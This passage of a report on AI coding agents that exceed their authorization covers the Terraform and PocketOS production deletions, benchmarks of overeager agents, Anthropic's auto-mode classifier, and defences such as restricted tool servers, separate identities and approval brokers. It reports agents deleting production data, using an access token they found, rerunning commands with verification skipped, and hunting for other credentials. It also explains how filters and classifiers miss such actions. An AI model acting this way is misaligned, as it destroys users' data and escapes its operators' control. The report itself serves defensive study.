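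A lock could have stopped the destroy command only if the cancelled run had happened to leave a stale one behind and made the command fail with an error. But that lock would have belonged to the agent's own earlier run, the one case in which HashiCorp advises using force-unlock, so the agent could have removed it as advised and still deleted the platform.

Shared state would have helped earlier in the evening. Terraform would have found the existing platform in its record and not started building a second one, so there would have been no duplicates to clean up. With the state on S3, the agent would also have had to upload the old file to replace the current one. If it had used `terraform state push`, Terraform would probably have refused, because a state created from scratch on the new computer would have had a different lineage. These protections come from keeping one authoritative record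 and checking its identity, not from the lock.

Deletion protection on the database would have been more useful, because AWS would have blocked the deletion whatever the state file contained. Reading Terraform's list of planned deletions would also have been more useful, because the list would have named the course platform. Grigorev describes the command in his timeline as automatically approved, so Terraform did not stop to show him the list and ask for confirmation.

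#### A day without the database

Grigorev had counted on the nightly backups. When he looked for the latest snapshot at about 11 pm, he found a record of its creation but no snapshot. AWS Support told him that the deletion request had also covered the snapshots. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan with a one-hour response time, which raised his cloud costs by about 10 percent. AWS found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the database contained 1,943,200 rows.

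He has since turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, moved the state file to S3 and created backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, an automated process now builds a database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works. It then deletes the previous night's copy, so one recent copy is always ready to start.

He also stopped letting the agent use Terraform. It no longer executes commands, and he reviews each plan and runs every destructive action himself. This may matter more than deletion protection, which he acknowledges somebody can switch off from the command line.

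### PocketOS: a token for domain names

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies and similar businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did it in a single request that took nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later, before he had his data back. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of Railway, which hosted the database.

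The agent had a routine task in *staging*, a copy of the system for testing changes before release. It ran into a problem with credentials and deleted a storage volume that held production data. According to both accounts, it did this with an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete data.

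Unlike the engineer's agent at Amazon, which inherited the engineer's permissions, this agent used a token that nobody had given it for the staging task. The token was on the same machine, where the agent could read it, and Railway's system accepted it as it would have from any other program.

#### Could a narrower token have prevented it?

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one gave full control. Abdelwahab contradicts part of this. Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token can be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

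A token limited to staging would have kept the agent out of production. However, these three kinds of token limit only where their holder can act and don't restrict which operations they can perform there. Railway also has a separate system that lets users grant outside apps more detailed permissions. Crane needed to manage domains for his services, presumably including the live ones, and a token for the production environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the volume. His complaint about operations therefore seems justified, though he was wrong about environments.

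#### Instructions and explanations

Crane believed Cursor's written rules were another safeguard. He points out that Cursor advertises protection against commands that could alter or destroy production systems, and that his project's rules told the agent to be careful. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it quoted a rule against destructive commands and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

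Crane calls this a confession and treats it as proof that the agent knowingly broke its rules. The agent may have made such a guess, but a reply to an angry question can't establish that, and the Replit agent's story about panicking has the same weakness. A record of the files opened and the commands run before the deletion would be better evidence.

The rule it quoted was also too narrow to fully support Crane's argument. It prohibits destructive *git* commands, which act on a code repository, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume does not involve a git command, though a careful reader would have understood the rule's purpose. Either way, the rule was an instruction to the model, and Railway's servers did not enforce it.

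Railway kept a volume's data for 48 hours after someone deleted it in the web dashboard, a safeguard that could have prevented lasting damage. But the agent sent its request to Railway's API, where deletion took effect immediately. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left ample time to undo the deletion.

#### Recovery

Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place as the volume, so they disappeared too. Crane restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

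Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab. The company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data center fire, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Crane's statement that the agent had destroyed the backups therefore matched what he could see, but the off-site copies still existed. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour. That hour must have begun when Cooper stepped in, since Crane was still waiting after more than 30 hours.

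Railway has extended the 48-hour delay to its API and now also delays the deletion of backups. It plans to make the scope of each token clearer. Crane had asked for a stronger measure, a confirmation by text message or email that an agent can't complete on its own. Railway's delay still lets an agent go ahead, but the mistake can be reversed if somebody notices in time.

### Override, missing lock or unenforced request

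The Kiro outage involved an override only if Amazon's systems normally enforced a second approval. In the other three incidents, no lock protected the data, so the agent had none to override.

| Incident | Override | Missing lock | Unenforced request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | None | No barrier between the agent and live data | Code freeze |
| Kiro | Possible, if the role was exempt from an enforced approval | Possible, if no software enforced the approval | Possible, if approval was only a custom |
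| DataTalks.Club | None | No deletion protection | None at the time of the deletion |
| PocketOS | None | No delay on deletion through the API | Written rules for the agent |

Two of these entries are debatable. Terraform normally requires confirmation before it destroys anything, and the command run at DataTalks.Club skipped that prompt. But a lock has to be able to stop someone who wants to continue, and this prompt could not have stopped the agent, which was running the command and could have typed "yes" itself.

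Railway's 48-hour delay never applied to its API, so the agent in the PocketOS incident had no delay to bypass, although Abdelwahab describes it as having skipped past Railway's protections. Any program that deleted a volume through the API would have had the same result, including a script written by a careful engineer. Amazon's deletion protection for databases does apply to API calls.

None of the accounts describes an agent using Terraform's force-unlock or merging code with GitHub's `--admin` option, but this is weak evidence of how often agents do so. These four incidents became news because the damage was large and the people affected spoke about it. People have little reason to report an agent that clears a stale lock without causing harm.

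Supervised padlock removal is therefore a useful model for at most one of the four incidents. At Amazon, a second person could have asked whether Cost Explorer was still in use before the agent deleted its environment. In the other three, the data had no lock, so someone had to add one first. Replit has since done so by denying its agent permission to change the production database, and Grigorev by turning on deletion protection, which anyone with sufficient rights in his AWS account can turn off. If he gave the agent those rights again, it could turn off the protection, and the outcome would depend on whether it stopped when its deletion request was refused.

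## Experiments on whether agents stay within their authorization

In 2026, several research groups tested whether coding agents do only what their users have authorized. They gave agents routine jobs in isolated test environments and recorded what the agents changed. Unlike news reports, these tests include the runs in which nothing went wrong, so researchers can calculate how often agents exceed their authorization. Few of the tasks involve locks, and most of the results concern how far an agent goes beyond its instructions when nothing stops it.

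### Vague instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes UnderSpecBench, a benchmark with 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting a stale branch or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behavior. The agent works in a container with restricted network access. It uses real tools when they are light enough to run there, and imitations of heavier ones such as Kubernetes' `kubectl`. It never needs confirmation to run a command.

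For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 others from it by swapping phrases. The instructions vary in three ways:

- *Intent clarity* (four levels) is how plainly the instruction states the action.
- *Target certainty* (four levels) is how precisely it identifies the object, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates.
- *Blast radius* (two levels) is whether the action affects a contained system or a shared or production one.

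This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 instructions per family and 2,208 in total. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, so differences in behavior should come from the wording.

After each run, a program compares the environment with its earlier state. It records a *wrong target* if the agent changed an object other than the intended one, and *excess scope* if the agent did more than the task required. For example, if the task is to delete one temporary branch, deleting a different one counts as a wrong target, and deleting every temporary branch counts as both errors. A run is a safe success only if the agent did what was intended and nothing more.

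#### How often agents went too far

Ji and colleagues report in their abstract that 55.8 to 67.8 percent of "runs" violated at least one of these boundaries. Their results tables show that these are percentages of "acted runs", those in which the agent changed something, as they say in their findings. The last column below divides the violations by the acted runs.

| Agent program and model | Agent acted (% of all runs) | Violation (% of all runs) | Violation (% of runs with an action) |
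|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 58.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 32.2 | 56.0 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 55.8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 32.6 | 67.8 |

Across all runs, then, agents went too far in 27.0 to 46.3 percent. (The paper's separate column for runs without any action does not fit these numbers. Together with the safe successes and violations, it adds up to between 115 and 121 percent.)

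These rates also depend on the mix of instructions. Only two of the 32 instructions fully state both the action and the target, and 24 leave the target uncertain. Ji and colleagues call their rates a lower-bound stress test, but this mix probably raises them. A company whose engineers usually name the server they mean should see fewer violations.

Naming the target made the most difference. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9 percent were safe successes when the instruction fully named the target, but only 8.6 percent were when the target was vaguest. Agents did not have to guess when several objects fit the description, but they still acted in 59.5 percent of runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9 percent when they had a full name.

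Blast radius made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the instruction described a contained system and 64.0 percent when it described a shared or production one.

Agents that stopped rarely refused outright, but some asked the user a question. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5 percent of all runs, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7 percent. The rate also varied with the program running the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs inside Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, and in 10.5 percent inside OpenCode. The researchers suspect that Codex gives the model a ready-made way to ask the user.

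### Two tasks about locks

Two of the 69 families directly concern overrides. `unlock-stale-workspace-lock` draws on HashiCorp's documentation of force-unlock, and `unfreeze-dev-release` draws on a newsletter article about code freezes. Ji and colleagues do not describe either family's setup or correct action, and they report results only as pooled figures for the groups to which the families belong.

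The lock task is in the group for infrastructure, capacity and observability, which had the worst results of the nine groups. Excess scope occurred in 77.2 percent of its runs and safe success in 12.6 percent. The freeze task is in the group for release orchestration, where excess scope occurred in 16.0 percent of runs.

The group of tasks behind the 77.2 percent figure also includes raising a processor quota and shortening how long a system keeps its logs, so the figure is not the rate at which agents misuse force-unlock. According to the researchers, agents exceed the scope of such tasks because the change goes through a shared mechanism, where one edit affects much more than the named object. Clearing a single lock by its ID has a narrower effect. The size of the group is unclear, since the paper lists seven families in it but counts only three when discussing its limitations.

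If the lock task follows the benchmark's usual pattern, the agent has to clear one stale lock and leave the others alone. A vague instruction might ask it to clear "the old lock" when several workspaces are locked, which would test whether it picks the right one. But the lock is stale by design, so the task probably doesn't test whether the agent first checks that the holder has stopped, the most important step in supervised removal.

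### Doing more than the user asked

Agents can also exceed their authorization when the task is clear. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an action *overeager* if the user did not authorize it, even implicitly, and it changes something or reads sensitive data. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and another holds the only copy of the credentials for a production system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

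The benchmark has 500 such scenarios, each with *traps*, actions that would go beyond the request. The researchers tested each scenario with scripts that imitated cautious, moderate and overeager behavior, and kept it only if the cautious script set off fewer traps than the overeager one. They then did about 7,500 runs, using four agent products and six models. They logged the agents' built-in file tools as well as their shell commands, because a record of commands alone would miss many edits.

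#### Stating the scope

In a smaller experiment with 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code two versions of each prompt, identical except that one stated what the user had authorized. Without that statement, the share of overeager runs rose from zero to 17.1 percent (13 of 76) with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers conclude that an agent given such a statement follows the text and stops working out the boundaries for itself. That is possible, but the statement also gives the agent information that the shorter prompt lacks, and the same information would probably help a new employee make fewer mistakes.

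The effect may be much smaller in ordinary use. When the researchers also varied four other features of the scenarios at random, removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Results from the small set also varied between rounds. Without the statement, a third model, MiniMax-M2.7, was overeager in 21.1 percent of runs in one round and 6.6 percent in another. Writing down the scope therefore seems worthwhile, but it doesn't reliably keep agents within it, as the ignored instructions at Replit and PocketOS also suggest.

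#### Products that proceed and products that ask

Three of the products tend to continue without asking, while OpenHands tends to ask first. The table gives the share of overeager runs for the three models that the researchers tested in all four products.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 (%) | MiniMax-M2.7 (%) | GLM-4.6 (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 69.9 |
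| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 73.5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 | 71.6 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 74.8 |

Overeager rates range from 5.4 to 27.7 percent in the products that proceed and from 0.2 to 4.5 percent in OpenHands. Sonnet 4.6 alone spans almost the whole range, so a model's safety result is hard to interpret without knowing which product the model ran in. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so it probably did not stay within bounds just by doing less. However, its overeager rates exclude runs that timed out.

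Fixed rules classified runs as overeager or not, and a person rechecked a sample of 50. The rules flagged every run in the sample that the person considered overeager, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from scenarios in which something changes between an agent's check and its action. Those scenarios are among the most frequent sources of violations in the products that proceed, so the rates for these products are probably somewhat too high. The gap between them and OpenHands is wide enough that it would likely remain after a correction.

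### A classifier in place of the user

Both benchmarks ran agents without a person confirming each action. Confirmation adds less protection than it might appear to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people approve without reading. But in August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent and reported that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. People evidently review plans more carefully than repeated command prompts.

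In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode, in which a classifier makes these decisions instead. Claude Code can read files, and edit files inside the project, without approval. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which is a language model (Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's original description). Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If this stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision.

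The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve something dangerous, and tool output, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

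Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6 | 17 |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8 | 5.7 |

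The second stage removes nearly all the needless interruptions but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17 percent is about nine actions out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. An employee refused or somebody later flagged each of those 52 actions, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, it treated a user's request to clean up a pull request as permission for a force-push. The administrator's request to merge a change in the earlier GitHub example is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't specify whether the agent may use `--admin`.

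#### Skipping a failed check

In one entry in Anthropic's internal incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips verification, which closely resembles using an override. In another, an agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS agent seems to have done. Anthropic designed auto mode to block both behaviors, but doesn't say how many times either occurred.

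Terraform's force-unlock would be a harder case for this classifier. The lock's owner and age appear in Terraform's error message, which is tool output, so the classifier would not receive them. It would have only the user's request to deploy and the agent's command with a lock ID, so it could not tell whether the lock belonged to the agent's own crashed run or to a colleague's live one. It would probably block the command, because its default rules cover changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. If the user had said "clear the lock if it's stuck", the command would appear to be authorized, but the classifier would still have no evidence that the lock was stuck.

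#### Testing people and the classifier

For its August report, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

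The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no data of their own to lose. An engineer reviewing a command for her company's live database would presumably be more careful, so 13.6 percent is a poor estimate for her. The decline over a session is more informative, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans that month, so it had an interest in a favorable comparison. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

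Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, report a smaller benefit. They used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which carrying out a development request carelessly causes harm. Harm occurred in 14.8 percent of tasks with auto mode and 19.7 percent with no approval step. In a second set of tasks, they hid the harmful behavior inside a program that the user had asked the agent to run. Auto mode prevented little of this harm, which occurred in 62.7 percent of tasks with auto mode and 71.6 percent with no approval step.

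The researchers substituted other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so these results don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. They also compared auto mode with their own approval system, which did better. But their explanation for the second result holds for any classifier model. In one task, the command `make migrate` also deletes three database tables, which isn't visible from the command itself. A force-unlock inside a deployment script would be just as hard to spot.

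### Newer models, and limits they cannot pass

The models in the two main benchmarks are no longer current, and a newer one may behave quite differently. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) uses 30 security-testing tasks in which the agent can reach its goal only by breaking the stated scope. An agent that finds a colleague's lock is in a similar position, since the right choice may be to leave the job unfinished. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.6 percentage points higher than the older Sonnet 4.6 on staying within scope and 10 points higher on capability, so its greater skill did not come with more overstepping. This comparison covers only two models from one company.

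*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, under restrictions enforced by the operating system. Under the strictest policy, the models' success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16 to 167 percent. Blocked agents retried, looked for another route or gave up. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or ended in a wrong solution, and few agents stopped early.

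The researchers also counted the actions that the policy blocked, but these counts don't measure deliberate overstepping. The agents weren't told about the policy and saw only ordinary errors, which a good engineer would also try to get around. Still, an agent that responds to a refusal by looking for another route could easily find an override if its credentials allowed one.

The wording of a restriction may also affect whether an agent respects it. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a run in which a litigation hold on a document, a legal order to preserve records, appeared as a plain fact without words of warning. The agent described the document as approved and sent it to all employees. In a different task, the same model halted at a fake compliance warning. These are single runs, but they are a reason for caution about notes such as "closed for disk replacement"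 on a Kubernetes node, which are also plain statements of fact.

### A test that is still missing

Research on agents that overstep harmless requests is recent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only the overeager benchmark in its category for the problem. Users' reports can't reliably show how often agents overstep, because people tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described a failure in how an agent handled a delegated task, including cases where it exceeded its authority. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users judged the more severe failures harder to notice, so the posts may leave out some of the worst cases.

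Running agents without confirmation reflects some real use. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed before auto mode became the default. The simulated workplaces are a bigger problem for studying locks. UnderSpecBench doesn't include a colleague who returns to find a lock gone, or a frozen run that resumes and overwrites the state file. An agent could clear a live holder's lock there without causing the damage that makes this dangerous.

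Wu and colleagues pair each dangerous task with a harmless one that has the same request and command. A researcher could adapt this method to locks by giving an agent the same Terraform error message in two environments, one where the machine holding the lock has been destroyed and one where it is still running. An agent that force-unlocks in both is not checking whether the machine still exists, and one that refuses in both leaves every stale lock for a person to clear. A useful agent would look up the machine and clear the lock only if it no longer exists.

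## Keeping overrides out of an agent's reach

In tests with enforced restrictions, some agents that were refused looked for another route. When an agent runs into a lock, the override is often the shortest route, and its operator's credentials may well let the agent use it. The table lists five defences from weakest to strongest, with the condition each depends on.

| Defence | Works only if |
|---|---|
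| Written instructions | The model follows them every time |
| Command filters | The filter's author has thought of every route to the override |
| Tools that leave out the override | The agent has no other access to the system |
| A separate identity without the permission | The service enforces the permission, and the agent can't reach a stronger credential |
| An approval credential that only a person can use | The person checks before approving |

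### Instructions and command filters

The maker of a coding agent usually writes a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives in every session. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) reproduces the prompt of OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Under this prompt, an agent that meets an obstacle should fix the underlying problem "rather than bypassing safety checks", and it should ask the user before changing shared infrastructure.

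Claude Code's prompt appears to include a rule about locks. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompt, but parts of it are visible while the program runs, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). In *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy on the personal website ironblue.pages.dev, an agent that finds a lock file should "investigate what process holds it rather than deleting it". Supervised removal also starts by identifying the holder. On a developer's own machine, the agent can do this by listing the running programs, but the holder of a Terraform lock on S3 may be on a server that the agent can't inspect.

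Agents don't follow such rules reliably. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) write from experience that an agent may ignore an instruction, apologize, and soon ignore it again. Bui finds that agents routinely break instructions after 30 or more tool calls, when the prompt is far back in the conversation. A deployment often comes at the end of a long session, so an agent may encounter a lock when the rule about locks has the least influence. OpenDev therefore adds short reminders at the relevant moment, for example after a user has refused an action. Bui limits how often each one appears, because the model learns to ignore a reminder it gets on every turn.

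A company may not know all the instructions its agent receives. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco reports finding a passage in the Claude Code program that tells the agent not to ask for permission because the user isn't available. The program seems to add this passage only under some configurations. This is one user's report, but such a passage would undercut any rule that requires the agent to ask first.

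A command filter checks each command against a list before the agent can run it. OpenDev's filter blocks a few catastrophic commands, such as one that erases everything on a disk, and the user can't lift the block. A filter that forbids `terraform force-unlock` would stop an agent that runs the command by reflex. But an agent can usually get the same result in several ways, and the filter stops only those on its list. Vyskočil and colleagues consider such lists insecure because agents find ways around them, often just to finish the task. A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it blocks everything not listed. However, a coding agent has to run programs it has just written, and permission to do that lets it do almost anything else.

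### Tool servers that leave out the override

Bui prefers to make unsafe tools "invisible, not blocked". A model can argue for an exception to a rule against using a tool, or test the rule's limits, but it can't call a tool that the program never offers. In OpenDev's planning mode, for example, the agent has only tools for reading. Hiding a tool works less well when the override is well known. Terraform's public documentation, which describes force-unlock, was probably in the model's training data, and OpenDev's main agent can run shell commands. Hiding a dedicated unlock tool therefore wouldn't stop that agent from running force-unlock.

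Many agents reach outside services through a *tool server*, a program that offers a fixed set of operations over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. GitHub and HashiCorp each publish one for their own service, and Red Hat's *Kubernetes MCP server* (2025) describes one for Kubernetes. All three have restricted modes.

| Tool server | Without further settings | Available restrictions |
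|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Reading and writing, with five groups of tools | Read-only mode, or a list of chosen tools |
| Kubernetes | Full control of the cluster | Read-only mode, or a non-destructive mode |
| Terraform | Public documentation, plus the customer's workspaces if the server has a token; destructive operations are off | A list of chosen tools or groups of tools |

GitHub's read-only mode takes priority over other settings. If an administrator turns it on and also requests a writing tool by name, the server leaves that tool out, according to GitHub (2026). A separate "lockdown mode" restricts only what the agent reads. In public repositories, it hides comments and other text written by people without push access, which may keep out planted instructions. In the default mode, the agent can push files to a branch. If it has the token of an administrator who may bypass the branch's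 rules, the push presumably bypasses them too, without an option like `--admin`.

Archestra's catalogue page, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for Kubernetes and OpenShift*, describes a read-only mode that blocks every creation, update and deletion, which also prevents an agent from reopening a node that a colleague has closed. A non-destructive mode may not prevent this. Glama's *MCP Server Kubernetes* lists a different server, with a tool for reopening, or "uncordoning", nodes and a non-destructive mode that still permits updates. Uncordoning is an update and destroys nothing, so an administrator should check whether the tool remains available in that mode. A third server, MKP, is read-only until somebody enables writing, according to its page on pkg.go.dev. That default is safer because a forgotten setting leaves the agent with too little access instead of too much.

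The Terraform MCP server includes a force-unlock tool. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference* says the tool is off unless `ENABLE_TF_OPERATIONS` is set to true, and that it also requires admin permission on the workspace. The same setting enables the tool that applies a run, so a team that wants its agent to apply changes also gets force-unlock and tools for deleting projects and teams. The team can avoid this with the `--tools` option, which limits the server to the tools listed.

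That list is useful even when destructive operations are turned off, because the server's tools for adding people to a team and for granting a team access to a workspace don't depend on that setting. An agent with an organization owner's token could presumably use them to make someone an admin.

Some developers give agents the override on purpose. Optum's *Terraform Operations Skill*, a set of instructions an agent can load, lists forced unlocking among its main uses. The community server shown in Glama's *force_unlock_workspace* offers the force-unlock tool unless it is in read-only mode.

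These settings restrict only what an agent can do through the tool server. An agent that also has a shell and can read the server's token can contact the service directly. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server is now generally available* promises that credentials stay in the environment where the server runs. If the server runs on the developer's laptop, the agent may be able to read the credentials there.

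### An identity without the permission

It is safer to give the agent its own account without permission to use the override. The service then rejects the override whichever tool or command the agent uses.

Red Hat shows how to limit an agent's access to a cluster. An administrator creates a service account for the agent, gives it a read-only role, and issues a token that expires after a set time, such as two hours. The token goes into a configuration file separate from the administrator's. Red Hat treats the tool server's read-only mode as an extra safeguard in case the account's permissions are too broad.

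The administrator's configuration file is still on the same laptop. If the agent's shell runs under the administrator's login, the agent can read both files and use the more powerful one. Vyskočil and colleagues avoid this in Terok, their open-source environment for coding agents, by running the agent in a container and keeping credentials outside it. They treat the agent as untrusted and rely on the host's operating system and the container software to confine it.

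An account's permissions thus determine only part of what an agent can do. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) describe three developers on one team who had turned off their agents' approval prompts and had credentials for production databases on their machines. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. The developers had created both tables temporarily for debugging, so the team lost nothing, but no control would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table. The authors work for a security vendor and withhold the underlying records, so the case shows how such a gap can arise but not how common it is.

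One recommended remedy is to give agents read-only access to production by default and to grant more access briefly when a task needs it. Testing every affected configuration afterwards is also recommended. To test a lock, an engineer could create one in a practice workspace, try to clear it from inside the agent's environment and confirm that the service refuses.

On some systems, an agent's account can't do its job without the override. For example, an agent that runs Terraform on S3 under its own account needs permission to delete lock files, and that permission also lets it override a lock.

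### An approval that only a person can give

A separate identity fails if the agent finds somebody else's token, as happened at PocketOS. A company can make the override require something that isn't stored on any computer, such as the touch of a physical security key for each removal, so that a copied token or an open login session isn't enough.

The approver also has to see what she is approving. If the agent controls her computer, it could start a removal just as she expects an ordinary login prompt, and she might touch the security key without thinking. An approval page on a separate device that shows the lock's ID and holder makes this mistake less likely. Codes sent by text message or email are weaker because some agents can read their users' messages.

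### A broker between the agent and the cloud

A *broker* is a service that holds a powerful credential so that an agent can make changes without having the credential itself. The broker accepts only a few kinds of request, which don't include the override, and carries out those that meet its rules.

Brooker describes the same idea as a box around the agent with a single opening, a *gateway*. Network controls prevent the agent from contacting anything else, and the gateway checks each request against fixed rules. In his example, a refund agent can issue only refunds below 500. The gateway rejects a refund of 600 even if the agent has misunderstood a customer or followed a planted instruction. Brooker uses his employer's products as examples, but a company could build a gateway with other software.

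For Terraform, a broker could accept four requests:

- plan the changes in a named commit
- apply a commit that a person has reviewed
- show the current lock record
- file a request to remove a lock

The agent supplies a workspace name and a commit ID instead of a command, so it can't add an option such as `-lock=false`. The broker fetches the configuration from the protected branch, runs Terraform on its own machine and returns the output. This solves the problem with S3 because the agent needs no permissions there.

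The broker must not run whatever the agent writes. Terraform configurations can start other programs, and those programs would run with the broker's credential. The broker should therefore apply only reviewed commits, and plan unreviewed ones on a machine with read-only access. For the same reason, the agent must not be able to change the broker's code or settings.

A broker becomes a valuable target for intruders. An outage stops every agent's deployments, so people need an emergency route around it. The broker can also crash and leave a stale lock of its own.

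### Removing another pipeline's lock

Suppose an online shop keeps its Terraform state on S3. An agent working through the broker and the payments team's automated deployment pipeline both change the same workspace. At 14:10, the agent asks the broker to apply a reviewed commit that adds storage for invoices. The broker finds a lock, which the payments pipeline took at 12:50, and returns the lock record.

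The agent stops there. It files a removal request with the lock record and the commit it was trying to apply, and notes that the change isn't urgent. The request goes to the operations engineer on call, who did not assign the agent its task. The agent can then work on something else.

1. *She checks the run.* She opens the pipeline's log herself instead of relying on the agent's description. The job has produced no output since 12:58, and its machine doesn't respond. If it were still producing output, she would reject the request and the agent would wait.
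2. *She closes the workspace to new work.* She tells the broker to refuse changes there and disables the payments pipeline, so that nobody can start a run as soon as the lock is gone.
3. *She ends the run and revokes its access.* She deletes the machine and waits until the cloud provider confirms that it no longer exists. She also revokes the run's temporary credentials, in case a copy of the program is running elsewhere. The pipeline gets new credentials for each run, so this doesn't affect any other deployment.
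4. *She contacts the owner.* The payments engineer who started the run says that it was creating a copy of the payments database. They find the copy in the cloud account, but the state file doesn't list it.
5. *She clears the lock.* She approves the removal with her security key. A small removal service confirms that the lock still has the ID in the request and that the machine is gone, then deletes the lock file.
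6. *She records why.* The entry includes the reason, the evidence and the unfinished database copy.

The payments engineer then adds the copy to the state file and restarts the pipeline. When the pipeline finishes, the operations engineer reopens the workspace to the broker, and the agent requests a new plan.

If the payments engineer had not answered, she could still have cleared the lock after making reasonable efforts to reach him. The pipeline would have stayed disabled until he confirmed he knew about the removal, as the mechanic's badge was at the packing plant. If the run might just be slow, she would call him before ending it, because stopping a healthy run can leave more to repair than waiting.

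The old run must take a new lock, read the current state and make a new plan instead of continuing from where it stopped. Terraform's serial check on saved plans isn't enough. The run stopped before it saved anything, so the serial might be unchanged, and Terraform would accept a plan that creates the database copy a second time. The pipeline should therefore delete its saved plans whenever somebody clears its lock. If S3 could check fencing tokens, it would also reject a late write from a run that was unexpectedly still active.

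#### What each identity may do

| Identity | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Propose commits, send the broker its four requests | Contact S3 or the cloud account, approve a removal |
| Broker | Apply reviewed commits, release its own locks | Clear another holder's lock |
| Payments pipeline | Deploy payments changes, release its own locks | Clear another holder's lock |
| Operations engineer | Stop runs, revoke credentials, approve removals | Approve a request that she or her own agent filed |
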